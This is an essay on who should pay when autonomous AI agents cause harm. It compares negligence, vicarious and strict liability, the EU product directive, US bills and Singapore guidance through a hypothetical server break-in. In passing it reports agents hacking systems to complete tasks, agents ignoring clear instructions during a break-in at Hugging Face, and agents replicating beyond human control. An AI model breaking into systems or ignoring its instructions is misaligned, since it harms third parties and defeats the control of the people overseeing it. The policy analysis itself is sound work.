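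Schneier's argument is convincing for an airline, which chose the chatbot, profits from it and can afford to pay. It is weaker for Nora, who can't train her agent or inspect how it works. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* also points out a technical obstacle. An employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed a tort (a civil wrong). Strictly speaking, an AI can't commit one because it has no legal duties. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, or a legislature could give agents legal duties of their own. The institute prefers legal duties because comparing AI systems with people may hide how they differ.

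Assigning liability gets harder when agents delegate work to other agents. Srinivasan (2026) considers an agent from one company that hands work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. Vicarious liability requires someone who authorised the work, and product liability assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts, but here the first agent chose the parts while it was running. It still seems fair to start with the company that built the first agent, since that company decided to let it choose other agents.

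### The EU's revised rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by a defect in their product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

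Software now counts as a product, whether it comes on a disk or runs on the maker's servers. A model inside Nora's agent would be a component, so if the defect lay in the model, Felix could claim against the model-maker as well as the tool-maker. Each would owe him the full amount, so if one were bankrupt, he could still claim all of it from the other. The companies would have to settle their shares between themselves. Nora, as an ordinary user, would owe nothing under the directive.

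The directive also covers products that change after sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can no longer do so if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a security update, within its control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it on the market, takes on the duties of a manufacturer. That seems fair to a business that puts an untested model into someone else's tool and sells the result.

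A victim usually has no access to the agent's transcript. Once Felix has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with some protection for trade secrets. He still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations:

| What the court presumes | When |
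|---|---|
| The product was defective | The maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| The product was defective | It obviously malfunctioned in normal use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

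These presumptions would help Felix a great deal, because he would not have to run the agent thousands of times to show why it broke in. The maker can rebut any of them, and good records would make that easier.

Even so, Felix would probably recover only a quarter of his loss. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but excludes data used for professional purposes. He could claim for the photographs but not the bookings. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, so PocketOS and Hugging Face could not have used it. Businesses have to rely on contracts and each country's negligence law.

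The directive also excuses a maker from paying if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. It is much narrower than California's foreseeability defence, because it depends on what anyone could have known rather than what a reasonable company would have expected. By now, a maker could hardly use it for an agent that breaks into computers to finish a task.

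### Two American bills

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the federal hacking law. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists its main terms:

- Operators, meaning those who run agents, would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not take reasonable measures to prevent it.
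- Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

Liability would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The rule for developers is a negligence standard, because it depends on what they should have known and whether their safeguards were reasonable. Felix would win against the tool-maker if it had left out the 2-cent filter, but not if it had done all it reasonably could. Nora would owe nothing, because she had no idea that her agent would hack anyone.

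"Should have known" is a sensible standard for awarding compensation but a harsh one for sending someone to prison. Criminal law usually reserves serious punishment for people who knew they were taking a risk, with exceptions such as deaths caused by gross negligence. The case for prison is much stronger against an executive who read the warnings and ignored them than against one who never thought about the danger.

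The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help Scott Shambaugh or the patient whose appointment the clinic's agent cancelled. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin proposed a broader bill in 2025, the AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, it would let government lawyers and private people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings.

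In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would have to pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Felix would then have a claim even if only an expensive human reviewer could have prevented the break-in.

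This table compares what the rules would do for Felix:

| Rule | Who pays | Ground | Result if everyone took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | No one by itself | Only removes the excuse of autonomy | Felix needs another rule |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Lack of reasonable care | Felix bears the $12,000 |
| Vicarious liability | Nora | The agent was working for her | Nora pays $12,000, if a court accepts that an agent can commit a tort |
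| EU directive | Tool-maker or model-maker | A defective product | Felix recovers $3,000 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer, or Nora if she knew | Failure to limit hacking reasonably | Felix bears the $12,000 |
| CLAIM Act | Developer | Its agent did the harm | The developer pays |

Much would depend on who counts as the developer. If the term covers only the model-maker, the tool-maker that could have added the filter might have little reason to add it.

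### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under current law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thinks existing liability laws would be more effective than new ones. On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify what would happen to companies that failed to do so.

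Existing law has some advantages. Judges can apply it now, even to an agent that nobody imagined when Congress was drafting a bill. Calo thinks negligence claims can push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security. Victims may not need to explain how the AI works. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may infer from the event alone that something was wrong. It could make the same inference about an agent that breaks into a campsite's server.

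But Bessent's sentence, read literally, describes strict liability, which Calo expects courts not to impose. Making creators liable for whatever they build would probably require Congress to pass something like Trahan's bill. If Bessent means only that careless creators should pay, that is roughly the current law, under which Felix gets nothing if everyone was careful.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects more strongly that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc quotes him. He is clearly right about some crimes that require intent. His claim holds in fewer cases for compensation, because a careless maker or user can already owe damages for negligence. How many depends on how much care courts come to expect. There are few precedents so far, and Eastland reports that legal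 experts doubt whether existing laws are strong enough.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he refused to treat agents as independent actors. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson sees no need for new laws yet, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

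Ferguson is right that talk of "rogue" agents can distract from the people who gave them their access. But he also said that when companies claimed to have lost control of an AI, records later showed that it had done what it was told. That does not fit the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents ignored clear instructions, or the case of Nora's agent, which did not do what she told it either. A company can be responsible for a tool that ignores its instructions, but only because it built or released such a tool.

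His view is also narrower than the slogan. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson would hold the maker of such a product liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. The two positions are consistent if a company is responsible for what its agent does without being asked, but not for every crime a customer commits with it. In any case, Felix could not sue under the FTC's statute, which only the government can enforce.

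### Singapore's guidance and Harvard's dogs

Singapore's IMDA framework of January 2026, by contrast, is voluntary guidance, with no direct penalty for breaking it. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, name the people accountable for it, decide which steps need human approval, and test and monitor the system. These measures apply before any harm occurs, when they can still prevent it.

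Such guidance can also matter in negligence cases, because nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with an agent. A judge in Felix's case could use the framework to question why the tool-maker had let the agent run any command. Following the framework would not prove that the tool-maker was careful, just as the tug owners could not rely on what other owners did.

According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, a separate Singapore discussion paper found that contract and negligence law can deal with many disputes about agents, though both need some adaptation. Contracts let a clinic and its tool-maker agree in advance who pays for what, but they don't help Felix, who has no contract with anyone involved.

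At Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain have proposed a scheme modelled on medieval English law about dogs and wild animals. Farrar (2026) describes it in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* It classifies AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether some person or organisation can be held accountable for them:

| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
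|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong advice | "Fox": a freely copied model that gives bad coding advice |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that helps a hospital prioritise emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without human control |

If the law treated AI agents like dogs, owners would pay for the harm done by agents that resemble Pomeranians, and the law would regulate those that resemble pit bulls more closely. Medieval communities made a similar distinction when they tolerated foxes and killed wolves. The comparison with dogs works well because people have long accepted that an owner can be responsible for an animal that makes its own choices. Under traditional common law, an owner had to pay for a bite without proof of carelessness only if he knew that the dog was dangerous. Failed tests give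 a model-maker similar notice that its model is dangerous.

The scheme works only if an agent's owner still counts as its owner after losing control of it. Farrar describes the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI had trained the agents, launched them and paid for their computers, so by the scheme's own test they were escaped pit bulls. If losing control were enough to turn a pit bull into a wolf, nobody would be accountable for the worst failures of control.

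Whether an agent has an owner also depends partly on the law. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had a user all along, and he wants a rule that owners must be traceable. Under that rule, many agents that now seem ownerless would have identifiable owners.

### Blame, prevention and insurance

Negligence follows blame more closely than the other rules do, because it depends on what people could have known and done. The Hawley–Murphy bill applies a similar test to developers. Strict liability does not follow blame in this way, but someone can be made to pay without being judged a wrongdoer. Paying can discharge the no-fault duties that Goetze and Kiener describe. Strict liability also makes the maker pay for the risk it created across all its customers, regardless of which of them was unlucky.

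Vicarious liability for users is the hardest of these rules to defend when the user is a private person. Nora is not to blame, can do little to make the agent safer, and may not have $12,000. The tool-maker is a better choice on the last two counts, because it can add a filter for every customer at once and spread the cost over millions of bookings. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) adds that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

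However, another party can sometimes prevent harm more easily than the developer. In the PocketOS case, that was probably Railway, the host, which only needed to delay deletions. A law that made only developers liable would give hosts no reason to do this, so a developer that pays damages needs a right to recover part of the money from others whose choices contributed to the harm.

A rule that places the cost on someone who can insure against it works only if insurers will sell the cover. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $12,000 loss. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, or $1.2 million, which comes to $120 per customer. If the accidents are independent, the number of claims has this standard deviation:

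√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The insurer will therefore seldom see more than 130 claims a year and can plan for that. But many customers use the same model. If a bad update makes every agent fail one year in a hundred, the average is still 100 claims a year, yet the insurer pays nothing in ninety-nine years and $120 million in the other. It will either charge much more than $120 or exclude such events from the policy.

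Legal uncertainty also makes insurance harder to price. Lior told Insurance Business, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that the largest legal gap is uncertainty about which kind of liability applies. A clear strict liability rule might therefore be easier to insure than a vague standard of reasonable care, even though it produces more claims.

Strict liability threatens small developers most, because a $5 million judgment that a large laboratory could absorb would close a start-up. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI in general. But exempting small companies would leave their victims with nothing, even though a small company's agent can damage as many servers as a large company's. A start-up with $50,000 also has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than that however much harm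 it does. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would deal with both problems if premiums depended on how many people used the agent and how well the maker had tested it.

Another approach, which ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares with others, is to give companies immunity if they pass an audit. This would suit small developers, who would know in advance what they had to do. But audits miss rare failures, and people harmed by those failures would have to bear the losses themselves. A fairer version would protect audited companies from punitive damages but still require them to compensate the people harmed.

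Liability is harder to assign for open models. Under strict liability, a company that publishes a model's weights might have to pay for harm done by agents that strangers built years later from copies it could not recall. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. A business that builds a commercial product on such software is still liable if the free component makes the product defective. This is sensible, because the business chose the model, can test it and earns money from the result. But it would leave a gap if Nora had built her own agent at home from a free model and a volunteer's program, because Felix could then claim only against her, and only if she had been careless.

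If Felix never found out whose agent it was, he would have no one to claim against. Britain faced the same problem with hit-and-run drivers, and motor insurers there now pay into a fund that compensates the victims. Companies that sell agents or host models could finance a similar fund. Felix would get his $12,000, but not an explanation or an apology from the person who sent the agent.
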